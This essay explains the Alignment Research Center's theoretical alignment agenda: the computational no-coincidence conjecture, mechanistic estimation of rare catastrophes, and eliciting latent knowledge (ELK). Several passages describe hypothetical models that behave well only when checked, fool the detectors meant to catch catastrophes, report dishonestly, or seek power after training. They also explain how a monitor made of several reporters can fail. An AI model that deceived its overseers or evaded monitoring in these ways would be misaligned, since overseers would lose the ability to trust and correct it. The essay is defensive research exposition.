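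In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turned this into a conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which rearrange strings of bits so that no two inputs give the same output. Each input and output has 3*n* bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we should expect about a thousand such cases. The chance of finding none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has none because it turns the zeros into ones.

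The conjecture is that there is a fast program that reads a circuit and a fairly short explanation, and then accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the coincidence, some explanation makes the program accept, while for 99% of random circuits, no explanation does. This is weaker than asking for proofs, because the program may sometimes accept a circuit that doesn't have the coincidence. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a statement in complexity theory that most researchers believe is false.

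A trained network is also surprising, since it predicts its training data far better than a random network would. Neyman wrote that if the conjecture is false, ARC might lose faith that networks can be explained in its sense and change direction. Proving the conjecture would help ARC less than disproving it would hurt, because a proof would show only that explanations exist for one kind of coincidence in one kind of circuit. It would not show that anyone could find those explanations, or that they would distinguish a real diamond from a fake.

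Neyman thinks that if the computational no-coincidence conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't settle it, although someone might still find a checking program that appears to work. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) brings the conjecture closer to machine learning by using random neural networks as the baseline for what counts as a coincidence.

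### What ARC is trying to do now

Since 2025, ARC has worked on a more concrete problem. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as one can by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time.

Understanding a model's structure would help in estimating the risk of catastrophes too rare to turn up in tests. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone running the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see the catastrophe happen. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million runs in total, and then multiply the three probabilities.

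ARC requires the estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it hasn't formally defined. Roughly, the estimator must never assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. For example, suppose the estimator's explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0. If it then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, it may correct its estimate only for those 100 inputs. This requirement is meant to guard against models that behave well only when they are being checked.

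By November 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) believed it had a method that matched sampling for wide networks with random weights. It also had partial results for two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer is trained. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. Large trained networks are much harder because the estimator needs information about the structure that training has put into them. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* warns that continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag".

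This work doesn't directly address ELK. To estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe, developers need something that recognises catastrophes, and a clever enough model might fool it, as a thief fools the vault's camera. ARC hopes to avoid this by adding every fact the model learns in training to the estimator's explanation. If the model's plan relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows, the estimator could use that fact without anyone translating it into human language. But somebody would still have to define a good outcome mathematically, which the same post calls the most neglected part of the agenda.

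### The dispute over the standard

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, mentions ARC's reputation for unusually theoretical and abstract work. Many machine-learning researchers had told Christiano and colleagues that they doubted the value of such work because it lacked good feedback and was only tenuously connected to real risks.

Christiano and colleagues shared many of these concerns, but thought their game provided enough feedback. Either player could demand more detail, so they rarely argued about whether a counterexample defeated a strategy. This seems right for the strategies of 2021 and 2022, most of which quickly met a clear counterexample. It is less convincing for anomaly detection, which ARC spent years on, because the breaker can't properly attack a strategy that nobody can state precisely.

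A more basic objection is that the breaker's cases are too contrived. A penalty on complexity might work on every predictor anyone builds, particularly if capable models turn out to share human concepts, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would reject it because of an imaginary predictor with an enormous dictionary. ARC concedes that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. It accepts this limitation because the approach lets it consider many ideas quickly. A counterexample also doesn't show how likely a strategy is to fail, which developers would need to know when choosing between imperfect methods.

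Christiano and colleagues reply that people who are optimistic about alignment seem to hope either that ELK will turn out to be easy in practice, or that developers can keep to weaker AI systems, trained with methods such as debate, until those systems help to find a better solution. They had spoken to nobody who both expected ELK to be a real problem in practice and thought it would be fine never to solve it. They argue that worst-case research helps with both hopes even if the worst case is never solved. Experimenters can use counterexamples to decide which failures to look for, as in the tests that gave an oracle identical words from different situations. Knowing where ELK fails also helps developers judge how far to trust debate.

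Other critics might object that ELK is too narrow because it leaves out the hardest parts of alignment. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they don't engage with the incoherence of human values, the incentives of powerful optimisers, or what it means for an AI to accept correction. They expected to encounter some of these problems while working on ELK, and thought it would be easier to say what a solution should look like once a concrete situation required one.

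ARC also accepted that a perfect reporter wouldn't be enough to make AI safe. Developers could use its answers to reward only good outcomes and still get a system that behaves well in training and seeks power afterwards. ARC hoped that methods for ELK would also help with this problem, because both involve choosing an honest policy over a dishonest one with the same training loss. By 2024, ARC was treating this danger as a second central problem, and its recent work on rare catastrophes mainly addresses it. This gives the objection some support, although ARC never claimed that ELK was the whole problem.

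### Acting without a solution

If developers had to use a powerful AI before anyone had solved ELK, Christiano and colleagues would fall back on training many reporters with different regularization and rejecting any plan that even one of them flagged, so that only one reporter would have to be honest.

Extra reporters help more if they fail for different reasons. If each of 20 reporters had an independent 10% chance of being a direct translator, there would be an 88% chance of getting at least one. But the chances may not be independent. If the predictor is so large that direct translation scores worse than human simulation under every penalty, all 20 will be human simulators and none will report a hidden theft.

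Using many reporters also increases false alarms. If each of the 20 wrongly rejected 2% of safe plans, and their mistakes were independent, together they would reject about a third of safe plans. The developers would be tempted to drop the reporters that raised the most alarms nobody could confirm. This could remove the honest reporter, since people can't confirm its most important warnings.

Developers also must not reward reporters for raising alarms or disagreeing with one another, because a warning would then no longer be evidence of tampering.
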